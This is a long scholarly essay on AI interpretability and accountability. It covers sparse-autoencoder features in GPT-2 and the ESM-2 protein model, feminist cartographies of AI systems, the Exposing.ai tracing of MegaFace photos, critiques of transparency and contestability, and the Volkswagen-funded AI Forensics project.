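These findings are much weaker evidence about the rest of the network, because the methods look for what people can name. The J-lens can only return words, and more than 90 per cent of the variation in each layer lies outside the space it describes. A researcher who chooses the clearest features for a paper narrows the selection further. A network could therefore yield many nameable features and still contain many others that nobody could name.

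The names may also hide a difference in how networks group things. The Android feature covers phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Each of these has an ordinary description, but no English speaker uses a concept that combines them. Engineers can explain the combination by where the companies are based, and the capital E in "Einstein" by the spelling. Fazi could answer that they have explained how the grouping arose but still call it by a word that means something else. But the grouping may come partly from the autoencoder, so it is uncertain evidence for her too.

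Researchers could narrow the disagreement by giving people the names of a dictionary's features and asking them to predict which new passages activate each one. They would then delete every feature that people failed to predict, rebuild the activations from the rest and measure how well the language model still worked. If GPT-2 still scored close to the 0.980 achieved with its largest dictionary, the result would support Explanatory Optimism for that model. A large drop would support Fazi's position, though researchers would first have to rule out bad names as the cause.

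## A protein model and the limits of cultural criticism

Public databases record which parts of a protein bind a metal or cut other molecules, and many of the entries are based on laboratory experiments. Researchers who name a feature of GPT-2 have no comparable word-by-word record of the concepts in an English text. A network trained on proteins is therefore a good place to ask whether a feature's name can be wrong. Fabian Offert, Paul Kim and Qiaoyu Cai chose such a network, Meta's ESM-2, but they did so to show what critical AI studies misses by concentrating on chatbots and image generators.

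### Filling gaps in a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 standard kinds, and biologists write each as a letter. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. ESM-2, a Transformer, receives only the letters. It treats each letter as a token and computes an embedding for every amino acid from the others in the chain.

During training, the software picks about 15 per cent of the positions in a chain and hides the letter, swaps it for another or leaves it alone. The model then estimates the original letter from the amino acids on both sides. Training reduces

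loss = −log p(right amino acid, given the rest of the chain)

summed over the chosen positions. Take the chain M G P P ? P P, and suppose that the missing letter is G, for glycine. A model that gives all 20 amino acids the same probability has a loss of −log 0.05, or about 3.0. If training raises the probability of G to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69.

Knowing a protein's shape helps with this task, even though shape is not part of the task itself. Two amino acids that are far apart in the chain may touch once it has folded. If they have opposite charges, a mutation that changes one often does damage unless the other changes too. Related proteins in different species therefore tend to differ at both positions together, and a model can use the amino acid at one position to predict the amino acid at the other. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*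 (Parsan et al., 2025) cites research which found that protein language models predict structure mainly by memorising and retrieving such patterns.

To predict a protein's shape, a larger program called ESMFold passes ESM-2's embeddings to two further networks, which calculate where each atom goes, according to *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*. ESMFold is less accurate than Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which first compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, but 10 to 100 times faster. Lin, Akin, Rao and colleagues (2023) report in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model* that Meta used ESMFold to predict more than 617 million structures, over 225 million of them with high confidence. Most of the proteins came from microbes that biologists know only from genetic material collected in places such as soil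 and seawater.

### What kind of knowledge does a Transformer produce?

Offert, Kim and Cai (2024), in *Synthesizing Proteins on the Graphics Card*, complain that critics of AI almost always look for a picture or a text that is "wrong" aesthetically, ethically or ideologically. This method fails with a table of atomic coordinates, because a critic can't see such faults by reading the numbers. Someone has to measure the protein to find a mistake, usually by growing a crystal and working out the protein's shape from how the crystal scatters X-rays. This can be slow, and some proteins don't crystallise easily.

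Offert and his two co-authors wrote their paper as part of the AI Forensics project. According to the project's *Interpretability and Accountability of AI Systems in the Sciences*, it started with protein folding because people had called it AI's one "win" that isn't just decorative. They ask what kind of knowledge the Transformer architecture produces, whatever its application, and what critics can learn about ChatGPT from a model of proteins.

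They begin with the history of the analogy between biology and language. In 1974, the biochemist Barry Robson proposed treating a protein's sequence and its shape as two messages, with the shape a translation of the sequence. He took this idea from Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with the selection of messages and deliberately ignores their meaning. The linguist Roman Jakobson held that studying DNA was like studying a language. Engineers who now speak of the language of proteins are continuing a decades-old analogy. Researchers working with ESM-2 suggested that protein sequences have "a deep underlying grammar".

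Before a Transformer's attention heads process a text, the software splits rare words into fragments, turns the fragments into embeddings and adds numbers that encode their positions. A language consists of separate words, whereas a vector space is continuous. Offert and colleagues conclude that the Transformer's way of processing tokens is "non-linguistic", even when the tokens come from English.

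A chain of 100 amino acids with only three possible positions each could take 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, shapes. Neither a cell nor a computer can try them all, so scientists need another way to think about the problem. The historian of physics Peter Galison distinguishes reasoning with images from reasoning with logic, and Offert and colleagues add an intuition about sequences. They think people can exercise this intuition only through language, which would explain why scientists describe proteins as language. They call the result an "epistemic detour". Scientists write a physical object as a string of letters so that they can reason about it as a sequence, and the software then converts the letters into continuous numbers, which suit a continuous physical process. The paper recommends that critics borrow methods from the history of science and pay attention to particular architectures.

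### Where the argument doesn't fit the model

The historical part is well documented, but the technical part fits ESM-2 less well. ESM-2 treats each amino acid as a token, so it has no words to split into fragments, and one of the three steps is missing from the case Offert and colleagues chose. The other two steps don't support their claim that no recurrent network (an older design that reads one token at a time) provides the same knowledge. Recurrent networks also use embeddings, and Word2vec, the paper's own example of an embedding model, isn't a Transformer. The paper describes attention, which sets the Transformer apart, but bases little of its argument on it.

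It is also doubtful that continuous numbers make a process non-linguistic. An old telephone line carries speech as a varying voltage, yet the listener still hears sentences. Offert and colleagues concede part of this when they write that the models work precisely because engineers treat proteins like language. They defend the analogy as a technique, not as a description of proteins. The comparison with ChatGPT is useful in this form because if a Transformer can fill gaps in protein chains that nobody wrote or reads, its success with English is weaker evidence that it has found something unique to human language.

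The paper also attributes ESMFold's coordinates to ESM-2 and says that ESM-2 models MGnify90, a collection of the microbial sequences. But Meta trained ESM-2 on about 65 million sequences from another collection, UniRef, as *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* reports. The error about coordinates affects the argument, because Offert and colleagues call ESM-2 a "pure" language model that learns to translate sequence into structure. Filling gaps doesn't teach a network to place atoms. ESMFold learned to do that from measured structures and about 13 million AlphaFold predictions, according to *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies*, so much of what it learned about shape came from outside the gap-filling task.

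Offert and colleagues hardly use measurements in their reasoning, although measurements are the main thing a protein model offers that a chatbot doesn't. They read the history and the architecture but don't examine ESM-2's activations.

### Matching features to a database

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters and six layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on its activations for five million proteins. Each layer produces 320 numbers per amino acid, which the autoencoders represent as combinations of 10,240 features.

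For names they turned to Swiss-Prot, the part of the protein database UniProt that curators have reviewed. They sampled 50,000 proteins and converted the entries into 433 concepts that either apply to an amino acid or don't, such as lying in a zinc finger, a structure that often grips DNA. A feature's strength is a matter of degree, so they also had to choose a threshold above which it counted as "on". They tried five thresholds for each pair of feature and concept and kept the best. The score for a pair is

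F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of amino acids with the label among those the feature marks. Recall is the share of labelled regions in which the feature marks at least one amino acid. A feature and a label counted as a match if F1 was above 0.5 in both halves of the protein set.

Counting recall by region instead of by amino acid makes a large difference. One feature marks just two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long, and was never wrong on the 45 examples in the test set. Its recall is 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02 when counted by amino acid, but both are 1 when counted by region. Counting by region seems reasonable because the feature reliably finds the domain. But the database label describes the whole domain, so it is a loose name for a feature that responds to two positions in it.

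| Units examined | Number per layer | Most matches in any layer | Different concepts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2's own units | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| Autoencoder features | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Features of ESM-2 with shuffled weights | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

Simon and Zou stress the difference between 46 units and 2,548 features, but there were 32 times as many features as units, so the shares are 14 and 25 per cent. The increase from 15 to 143 concepts is more impressive, though a larger set of features is also more likely to contain a match for any given concept.

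The shuffled network shows that a long list of features isn't enough. Its autoencoders had just as many features, and hundreds responded to a particular amino acid, but none matched a biological concept. The automated tests that Heap and Lawson's group used barely distinguished trained language models from random ones, but the difference is obvious when Swiss-Prot is the standard.

A feature can match a concept and still be misnamed. Three features matched "TBDR beta-barrel", a barrel-shaped part of certain proteins in the outer membrane of bacteria. Their scores were 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Simon and Zou found that only the first was specific to these barrels, while the other two responded to beta barrels in general. If the third feature found every TBDR barrel, its score of 0.611 would mean that only 44 per cent of the amino acids it marked belonged to one. At the cut-off of 0.5, the figure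 could be as low as a third.

### Features that matched nothing

Swiss-Prot concepts labelled less than 20 per cent of the features across the layers, so Simon and Zou also used a broader method. They chose 1,200 features at random and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table for each one. The table listed proteins that activated the feature to different degrees, with their names, functions and other database entries. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other proteins. The median correlation between the predicted and measured values was 0.72, and the predictions were almost as accurate for features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly as for those that matched it closely.

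Claude predicted only the highest activation in each protein, not where it occurred. A description such as "responds to kinases" (a large family of enzymes) could therefore score well even if the feature responded to a short motif that most kinases share. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a 2026 study, still relied on experts to interpret its features by hand.

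Some apparent errors were gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature marks a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif that helps certain enzymes bind metal. Swiss-Prot labeled the motif in all but one of the proteins that strongly activated this feature, and another database, InterPro, recorded it in the remaining protein. Another feature pointed to possible binding sites in enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, but Simon and Zou say these need further validation.

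Reviewers on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, asked whether a neural network was necessary for this. They thought BLAST, a standard program that searches for similar sequences, could probably have supplied the missing labels. They also asked why the study used only the smallest ESM-2. Parsan's group has since trained autoencoders on a version with 3 billion parameters and found them much better at discovering biological concepts.

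An unmatched feature may also represent something biologists haven't recorded. Experiments to establish a motif are slow, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one specialised database had only about 350 curated motifs in 2025. But the feature may equally be a product of the autoencoder, and its absence from Swiss-Prot doesn't show which it is.

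### Can a name be wrong here in a way that a cultural name can't?

Names for cultural patterns can be wrong too. Offert and Bell found that they had read deserts into the picture for "sunglasses", and "Golden Gate Bridge" would be the wrong name for a feature that responded to every bridge. Researchers can find such mistakes by looking at more examples.

Protein biology and art criticism differ when people agree about the examples but dispute the name. An experiment can test whether part of a protein binds a metal, whatever anyone calls it, and can prove every biologist wrong. Whether a painting shows a nude or a naked body depends partly on how people use the two words, so Kenneth Clark and John Berger could disagree about the same canvas and no measurement of it would settle the matter. A critic's name for such a pattern can still be badly argued or fit the pictures poorly.

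The outside check is useful only if researchers accept that it can show they are wrong. If they could treat every false positive as a missing label, they would never have to reject a name. Simon and Zou were right to look for confirmation elsewhere, but InterPro identifies many motifs by comparing sequences, so its agreement is additional evidence rather than experimental confirmation.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* matches features to labels such as "ATP binding site" and compares them with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a protein. The more positions at which a mutation weakened a named feature, the more function the protein lost. The features had been trained without these measurements, so their training did not guarantee this result.

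Even if a feature's name matches known biology, that doesn't show that the model uses the feature. To test whether it does, Simon and Zou intervened on three features that respond to glycine at every third position, a pattern typical of collagen. In the sequence M G P P ? P P, they raised the features' strength only at the G, and glycine became more likely at the gap three positions later. Changing features that respond to any glycine affected only the position where they made the change. PREreview's reviewers wanted a harder test, such as generating a kinase.

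Experiments on the model and on the molecule can also support different conclusions. Parsan and colleagues changed features so that ESMFold predicted a structure with more of its surface exposed to water, while the sequence stayed the same. This is good evidence that the features affect the prediction. But altering the network doesn't change the real protein's shape, so if the original prediction was accurate, the new one is wrong about the protein even though the intervention succeeded.

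These methods could also test Offert and colleagues' claim that Transformers produce "a new class of knowledge". The unmatched features are the obvious place to look. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) suggest that some unmatched features that help with predictions may play a role in unknown mechanisms. A laboratory could mutate the positions where an unnamed feature is strongest, along with other positions that evolution has preserved equally well. If the first set of mutations did more damage, the feature would track something real. Biologists would then presumably study it and name it, and it would become ordinary biology. A feature would support the claim of a separate class of knowledge only if it kept predicting experiments correctly while biologists who had studied it still couldn't say what it responded to.

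## Explaining a system by mapping the people and data behind it

Simon and Zou had to examine ESM-2's internals to name its features. Someone whose wedding photographs ended up in a facial recognition data set would probably be less interested in a network's features than in who took the pictures, who marked the faces and which companies have the results. The network's weights don't contain this information, but a researcher can find it through licences, research papers, patents and interviews.

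### From explainability to response-ability

Goda Klumbytė, Hannah Piehl and Claude Draude wrote two short workshop papers on this kind of explanation at the University of Kassel, as part of AI Forensics. *Towards Feminist Intersectional XAI* (2023) examines how explainable AI would change if its designers started from feminist theories of knowledge. One of these is Donna Haraway's idea of situated knowledge, that everybody knows things from a particular position. Haraway argues that knowing the position behind a claim makes it easier to hold its maker accountable, but she doesn't infer that all views are equally good. According to standpoint theory, research should begin with the perspective of people with little power, because they see aspects of a hierarchy that those above them miss. "Intersectional" refers to Kimberlé Crenshaw's argument that disadvantages such as those of race and gender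 combine into specific forms of discrimination.

The paper derives four principles from these theories. Designers should try to reduce inequality, not merely notice it, and should study how power affects the explanations they produce. They should also look for forms of explanation that don't appeal only to a supposedly universal reason. Finally, they should put marginalised people at the centre, for example by designing explanations with them.

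The aim is "response-ability", the capacity to evaluate an AI system critically and respond to it. If a benefits office tells a claimant that a gap in her rent payments lowered her score, an engineer might check whether the explanation is true and whether she understood it. Klumbytė and colleagues would also ask for whose benefit the office wrote it, what it left out and whether she can do anything with it.

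They aren't sure how far anyone can turn the approach into a method, and they think it would have to handle one case at a time rather than be scaled up. They also wonder whether companies would adopt it, and whether a theory from the Global North suits other places. The principle about forms of explanation is the least developed, because the paper gives no example of an explanation that works differently. Response-ability seems easier to test than Berry's "understandability", because an office could give claimants different explanations and compare how many appeal and how many appeals succeed.

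### What goes on the map

*Explaining the ghosts* (2023), by the same researchers, proposes cartography as a method. The ghosts are the people who label data and maintain systems. Users rarely see their work, and companies often pay them badly. In feminist theory, a cartography is a text, a picture or both that maps or traces a phenomenon. Its makers work from a stated position and use a few guiding concepts, such as gender. A cartography of an AI system treats data collection, labelling and maintenance as parts of the system. Its makers ask who benefits from the system and who loses, and they have to decide in each case where the system ends.

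One of the paper's examples is *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018) by Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler, which charts the labour, natural resources and technology that a smart speaker requires. The other is from Klumbytė and Draude's earlier work with Alex Taylor, in which a team of practitioners in human-computer interaction mapped PredPol, a predictive policing system. The team looked for relations of "construction, disruption and interference" in the system's infrastructure and social surroundings. The instructions encouraged them to consider social and technical elements, values and the system's operating logic.

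Such a map could include a loop in which police officers record more crime in the places they patrol most, and the software then uses those records to send them back. Inspecting the software's parameters would not reveal this loop, because the patrolling and recording happen outside the software.

Klumbytė and colleagues don't report what the team learned from the PredPol map or whether anyone changed a design because of it. They call their text a position paper and leave open who would make such maps, what skills they would need, and whether cartography should be more than a set of guidelines that sensitise designers. The map's makers were professionals, not residents of heavily policed districts, which is odd for a method that gives priority to marginalised perspectives. The team mapped effects the system might have, so a reader would need to know which links have evidence behind them.

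### From Flickr albums to facial recognition

Exposing.ai provides such evidence for the data behind facial recognition. According to the project's page, *Exposing.ai*, Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace run the site, which grew out of their earlier project MegaPixels and is now part of the AI Forensics toolkit. One of its investigations, Harvey's *MegaFace* (2021), follows photographs uploaded to Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Flickr encouraged users to choose Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse their pictures under certain conditions. By 2010 it had more than 100 million pictures with such licences.

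| Year | Collection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | YFCC100M | Researchers from Yahoo Labs, Berkeley and elsewhere released 99.2 million Flickr photos and 800,000 videos |
| 2015 | MegaFace | University of Washington researchers took 3.3 million of these photos, from 48,383 accounts, and marked about 4.75 million faces |
| 2017 | MegaAge | The Chinese company SenseTime funded a collection for analysing age |
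| 2018 | TinyFace | Researchers used MegaFace to study low-resolution faces, such as those from CCTV |
| 2019 | DiveFace | A group in Madrid used MegaFace to train less discriminatory face recognition |

DiveFace shows why a fairness test can't replace this kind of research. A network might recognise every group of people equally well and still have been trained on pictures that families had posted for their friends.

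Harvey checked the licences of all 3,311,471 photos. Sixty-nine per cent prohibited commercial use, and every licence required credit to the photographer, which the data set didn't give. He counts one violation per photo for each commercial use, but concedes that it is unclear what counts as commercial use of training data. A court might decide that training needs no licence. The licence comes from the photographer, who may never have asked the people in the picture for permission.

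To find out where the data went, Harvey collected research papers that cited MegaFace, checked whether they had used it and put the institutions on a world map. The links he found vary in strength. Papers that report results on MegaFace show that the researchers used the photos. So does a 2018 Chinese patent that describes tests on MegaFace and reproduces some of its images. Harvey also lists download requests from Europol, the Turkish police and the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, drawing on documents that the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill had obtained. These requests show interest in the data, but the requesters may never have used it.

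A company known to have used a dataset may have used it to train its product or only to test it. Harvey names Amazon, Google, SenseTime, Tencent and N-TechLab, the maker of FindFace, among the companies whose technology MegaFace helped to advance. He also explains that vendors used MegaFace as a benchmark to compare their algorithms and advertise the results. A company that only tested its product on someone's wedding photo may have trained it on other pictures. Tracing a photo to a company therefore often doesn't show whether that photo affected the product the company sells.

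On 31 January 2021, Harvey launched a search engine for these data sets. According to KIM, a research group at the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, people can enter their Flickr username to see whether anyone used their photos. A woman who appears in her neighbour's album would have to know the neighbour's username, so the AI Forensics page overstates what the tool does when it describes it as a way to look for images of one's own face. The makers considered searching by face but judged the technology too inaccurate.

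People used this map, and it had consequences. In *Creative Commons Biometrics*, Harvey mentions the Canadian filmmaker Brett Gaylor, who found his honeymoon photos in MegaFace and made a film about it. KIM credits Harvey's earlier research with forcing Microsoft, Duke and Stanford to delete data sets, and Harvey attributes the withdrawal of Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M to a joint investigation with the *Financial Times*. Both accounts come from Harvey's side, so they may overstate his role. Deleting a data set also doesn't remove copies that others have already downloaded or change networks they have already trained.

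### Why seeing is not enough

Crawford and Mike Ananny published *Seeing without knowing* in 2018, the same year as her smart speaker map, and its argument is a challenge for anyone who makes such maps. The paper presents ten limitations of transparency as a way to hold algorithms accountable. Ananny and Crawford dispute both parts of the common assumption that people who can see a system can know how it works and govern it.

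Seeing a system doesn't guarantee knowing how it works, because even developers don't always understand their systems, which also change over time. Bates, Kennedy, Medina Perea and colleagues (2023), who build on the article in *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, consider it more dangerous to assume that knowledge brings the power to act. Someone who knows what an organisation does with data may still be unable to stop it. Bates and colleagues recall that the British government once expected open data to produce an army of "armchair auditors" who would hold public authorities to account.

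Bates and colleagues tried to make data systems transparent by producing written and visual accounts of them to use in discussions with the public. They covered systems at Britain's welfare department, the BBC and the National Health Service. The organisations knew far more than the researchers did, some facts remained uncertain, and the work took a lot of resources. Their experience suggests that researchers who map a system depend partly on the goodwill of the organisations they study. The team's proposals include stronger legal rights to information and a public say in what organisations disclose.

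Transparency can also hurt the people it reveals, as *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) notes in its account of Ananny and Crawford's argument. Maps that make hidden workers visible carry this risk. If a map named the firm and town where people label images for a chatbot, readers might demand better pay for them, but the client might also move the contract elsewhere. The workers should have a say in what the map shows.

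*Rideshare Transparency* (2024), which is about ride-hailing drivers, follows Ananny and Crawford in holding that revealing a system's parts and data isn't enough. This applies to training photographs as much as to weights. Gaylor could find his pictures in MegaFace, but that gave him no control over what the companies did next. Harvey's research had its effect through newspapers and through institutions that cared about their reputations. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) concludes more generally that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience.

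### Are there other means to the same ends?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that AI should be required to be interpretable at all. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021), a summary of Krishnan's paper of the same name, gives her reasons. Definitions of interpretability say that a system should be understandable, but leave unclear whether people should understand the prediction, the process that led to it or the reasons that justify it.

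Krishnan thinks that explaining what caused a decision can differ from justifying it, especially with neural networks. If someone asks a colleague why she gave a certain answer, she should give her reasons. An account of her neurons firing would not help, even if every detail were correct. Similarly, a complete causal account of a network could leave a rejected applicant without any justification for the decision.

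She also argues that people value interpretability as a means to ends such as fairness and reliability, and that there may be other ways to reach them. A bank that wants to know whether its model treats men and women equally can compare how often the model refuses men and women who would have repaid. The bank would need some data on refused applicants, perhaps from a trial in which it lends to a few of them anyway. Exposing.ai is another example, although Krishnan doesn't discuss it. Harvey could examine how researchers had used people's photographs without looking at any model's activations. As Pedeferri reports, Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability.

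Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had already described when other means are enough in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They accept that a program that sorts mail by postal code needs no interpretation, but argue that the need arises when engineers can't fully state what they want. A bank can test for the forms of discrimination it has thought of, but there may be others. Engineers noticed the unintended gender bias in word embeddings, for instance, only after building them. Krishnan's argument therefore works best where someone can write down the goal and measure it.

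### A match that the map would miss

A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong inside a network. Two companies train face recognition networks on the same photographs, with the same labels from the same workers, but from different random starting weights. Each network turns a face into three numbers. The first two describe the shape of the face, and the third responds to heavy glasses. The software reports a match if the cosine similarity between two faces' numbers is above 0.7.

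Anna and Beth have quite different faces but wear the same glasses. The first network puts Anna at (1, 0, 2) and Beth at (0, 1, 2), and the second puts them at (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). The similarities are

first network: 4 / 5 = 0.80

second network: 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20

The first network classifies Anna and Beth as the same person, and the second doesn't. A map of the photographers, licences, labellers and customers would be identical for both companies up to the training run, so it can't explain the difference. Counting the glasses in the training photos wouldn't explain it either. Starting weights may matter less in real networks, which have many more dimensions, but they clearly affected the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed compared.

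Krishnan could point out that a tester can find this mistake without examining the network's internals, by photographing a hundred people with and without glasses and counting the false matches. But the tester first has to think of glasses, and a network may have thousands of such tendencies. Looking at the activations could suggest what to test. Some of what a network computes may also never show up in its output, as Gurnee's group found with the J-lens.

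The case also limits Krishnan's distinction between causes and reasons. Anna's and Beth's score in the first network comes entirely from the third number, since the products of the other two are zero. This causal account doesn't justify the match, but it shows that the match has no good justification, because glasses don't identify anyone. That may be enough for a person who wants to challenge a decision.

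### What someone could use against a decision

Much recent work on explanations for affected people is about this kind of challenge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes it from recourse, in which a person accepts the decision and asks what to change. For example, a bank may tell a rejected applicant seeking recourse to pay off another loan first. An applicant who contests the decision argues that it was wrong because she would have repaid the new loan even without paying off the other one first.

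The paper finds that common methods of explainable AI are of limited use for contesting decisions. It examines counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have reversed the decision, as well as LIME and Anchors. LIME approximates the model around one case with a simpler model, and Anchors looks for a rule that nearly always leads to the same decision. An applicant who learns that earning another 200 euros a month would have reversed a bank's refusal still doesn't know whether the bank was wrong to refuse her. Evidence that the bank had recorded her income incorrectly would help her more, and this is one of the kinds of evidence the paper recommends.

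*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. This information need not be an explanation. If Anna learned that one in five matches with a score near 0.8 is false, she could argue that the police should not rely on hers, even if she knew nothing about the third number. The counterfactual "no match without glasses" would also help her, but only because everyone agrees that glasses are irrelevant, whereas few people would say that income is irrelevant to a loan decision.

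*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study with experts on explanations under the GDPR, sets a higher standard. It holds that people need to understand how the model works and why it reached a decision before they can contest it. This seems too strict for Anna, who could refute the match with proof that she was abroad that day. The requirement is more convincing if she wants to show that the system will keep mixing up other people.

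The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk would shift attention from Anna's case to the system. In *Beyond Transparency*, an undated manuscript that discusses events of 2025, she argues that counterfactuals help people get what they want but also give the state power over them. She imagines a child protection algorithm that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as give up alcohol or move house. The parents could hardly refuse, and they couldn't check whether the advice made sense. Publishing the technical details wouldn't help them much, because it mainly empowers experts, many of whom work for private companies.

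Pamuk wants governments to provide a "system-level justification" instead. It should be understandable to the public, appeal to standards that people have settled politically, and cover how the whole system distributes benefits and burdens. One of her cases is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department policy announced in March 2025 that used AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. In the first month and a half, 1,400 visas were reportedly revoked. Publishing the phrases that the software looked for would show students what to avoid posting, but it wouldn't explain to the public why anyone should lose a visa over a post, or who had decided that.

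Such a justification is much like a cartography, since both concern who made the choices and who is harmed by them. But officials can sincerely justify a system and still be wrong about what it does. After a public debate, a police force might promise that its software will confuse no more than one pair of people in 10,000. The software could meet that limit in a test on passport photos, for which people usually take off their glasses, and still lead the police to arrest Anna.

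## AI Forensics: one project with critics and engineers

A wrongful arrest like Anna's can have causes in the training photographs, in the network and in a police force's decision to trust its matches. Few researchers have the skills to examine all of these. "AI Forensics: Accountability through Interpretability in Visual AI Systems" brought media theorists, designers, digital humanists and computer scientists together under one grant to do so. Klumbytė's work on cartography, the protein study by Offert, Kim and Cai, and Leask's research on sparse autoencoders all came out of this project. (The campaign organisation AI Forensics, which investigates the algorithms of online platforms, is a different body.)

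### The plan and the grid

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, chose AI Forensics as one of seven consortia in a programme on AI and society. In December 2021, KIM HfG Karlsruhe (2021) announced a grant of €1.4 million over three years. The foundation's database record, *AI Forensics*, lists €1,283,800 for July 2022 to December 2025. Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher of media at the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design who later moved to Venice, led the project. His partners were Claude Draude at Kassel, Leonardo Impett at Cambridge, Fabian Offert at Santa Barbara and the computer scientist Noura Al Moubayed at Durham.

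The main product was to be an open-source toolkit. According to HfG Karlsruhe's *HfG research group KIM receives full funding from the Volkswagen Foundation*, it would help people examine models, data sets too large to view by hand, and the social history of their applications. It would give humanities scholars access to recent technical methods, and civic organisations, universities and industry could also use it. The plan also included investigations of facial recognition, humanitarian aid, design methods that take account of bias, and visual models in the sciences. At the launch, KIM HfG Karlsruhe (2022) described these four investigations as case studies for applying the toolkit.

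Engineers and critics would first build tools, and critics would then use them on real systems. Arif Kornweitz, for example, studies algorithms that aid organisations use to forecast violent conflict and migration. He places these algorithms in a long history of attempts to pacify foreign societies by collecting knowledge about them. A working toolkit would also let him test what a forecast depends on, perhaps by checking whether it rises whenever a region gets more newspaper coverage.

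The project's website sorts the work by stage (dataset, model or application) and by approach (technical, design or sociohistorical). For a facial recognition system, technical work on the data set could count how many people wear glasses, while sociohistorical work would trace who took the photographs. AI Forensics' *Subprojects* lists nine pieces of work. Going by their descriptions, they fit the grid roughly like this:

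| | Dataset | Model | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Exposing.ai (search engine) | Latent mechanistic interpretability | none |
| Design | Exploratory machine learning interfaces | Exploratory machine learning interfaces | Design interventions for social diversity |
| Sociohistorical | Exposing.ai (investigations) | AI in the sciences; Scopic regimes of neural wiring | Humanitarian sector; medicine; education |

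Six of the nine subprojects are at least partly sociohistorical, and Exposing.ai most clearly combines sociohistorical and technical work on the same object. The cell for technical work on applications is empty. This is the most awkward gap for a project with "accountability" in its title, because such work would include testing a system that an aid agency or a hospital actually uses.

One paper from Al Moubayed's group compares algorithms that predict which emergency patients will soon deteriorate, and another describes a model that generates chest X-rays with matching reports. The project's medical case study asked whether diagnosis could do without the traditional linear model of cause and effect. The two groups could have examined one diagnostic system together, but no publication on the project's timeline reports such a study.

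Impett's AI Forensics subproject, *Scopic regimes of neural wiring*, is harder to classify. He argues that critics look for culture in the training data and treat a network's design as if it were the natural part of seeing. Yet engineers can train a convolutional network entirely on fractals, patterns generated by a formula, and get a workable vision system that has never processed a photograph. The system still has a "way of seeing", which Impett wants to trace to components such as max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the highest of several neighbouring activations. If the four values in a small square are 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, the next layer receives 0.9 but no information about which corner it came from.

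The example supports Offert and Bell's argument that better photographs would not remove a network's perceptual bias. But fractals are also training data, and someone chose the formula that generates them. Researchers would have to train networks with and without max-pooling on the same fractals to find out how much it contributes, and that work is as much for computer scientists as for historians of vision.

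### What became of the toolkit

The website counts three subprojects as part of the toolkit, and they have little in common. Exposing.ai is the one the public demonstrably used. But its search engine had already been online for more than ten months when KIM announced the Volkswagen grant, and AI Forensics lists several other supporters, including Mozilla and the Weizenbaum Institute. The grant may have helped with Exposing.ai's later investigations.

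The other contributions are a planned benchmark from Durham and teaching materials that Eleanor Dare developed at Cambridge. The popular AI Forensics repositories on GitHub are copies of other people's projects (a PDF converter, a citation plugin and a mailing list's website). Project members published code elsewhere, such as the tools Impett and Offert used to measure CLIP's scores. A human rights group could use some of this material, but it would have to find and combine the parts itself.

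Impett still saw a need for such tools in the project's last year. In *They are locking the black boxes*, Impett (2025) argues that companies are closing off their systems, so researchers must develop new methods to analyse them and put them in context. This is also a reasonable explanation for the missing toolkit, since nobody in 2021 could have built a tool to open models that companies would later offer only through a chat window.

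### A benchmark for interpretability

In *Latent mechanistic interpretability*, AI Forensics' Durham group objected that researchers investigate networks by hand, which takes a lot of work, and usually explain one small algorithm inside a network rather than the whole network. The group wanted a benchmark for how far a given model can be interpreted mechanistically, and proposed training other models to do the interpreting.

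Suppose that engineers train 10,000 small networks on artificial tables of loan applicants. In half of the tables, the right answer depends on income alone, and in the other half on income and age. Another network, the reader, receives the weights of a small network and has to work out which rule it learned. On networks that the reader has not met before, guessing would be right half the time, so a suitable score is

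score = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5

If the reader is right about 90 per cent of the networks with one design and 60 per cent of those with another, the first design scores 0.8 and the second 0.2. A bank that has to justify its decisions would then have a reason to choose the first.

However, the score depends on the reader as well as the design, and a better reader might raise a score of 0.2 to 0.7. A high score would also show only that another network can extract the rule from the weights, while a loan officer looking at the same weights might still understand nothing.

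The larger difficulty is checking the answers. Engineers who invent the tables know the right rule, but nobody has a list of the rules that a network learned from real loan files. Such a list is harder to imagine for language models, because Leask and Bussmann's comparison of dictionaries found that the features change with the size of the dictionary.

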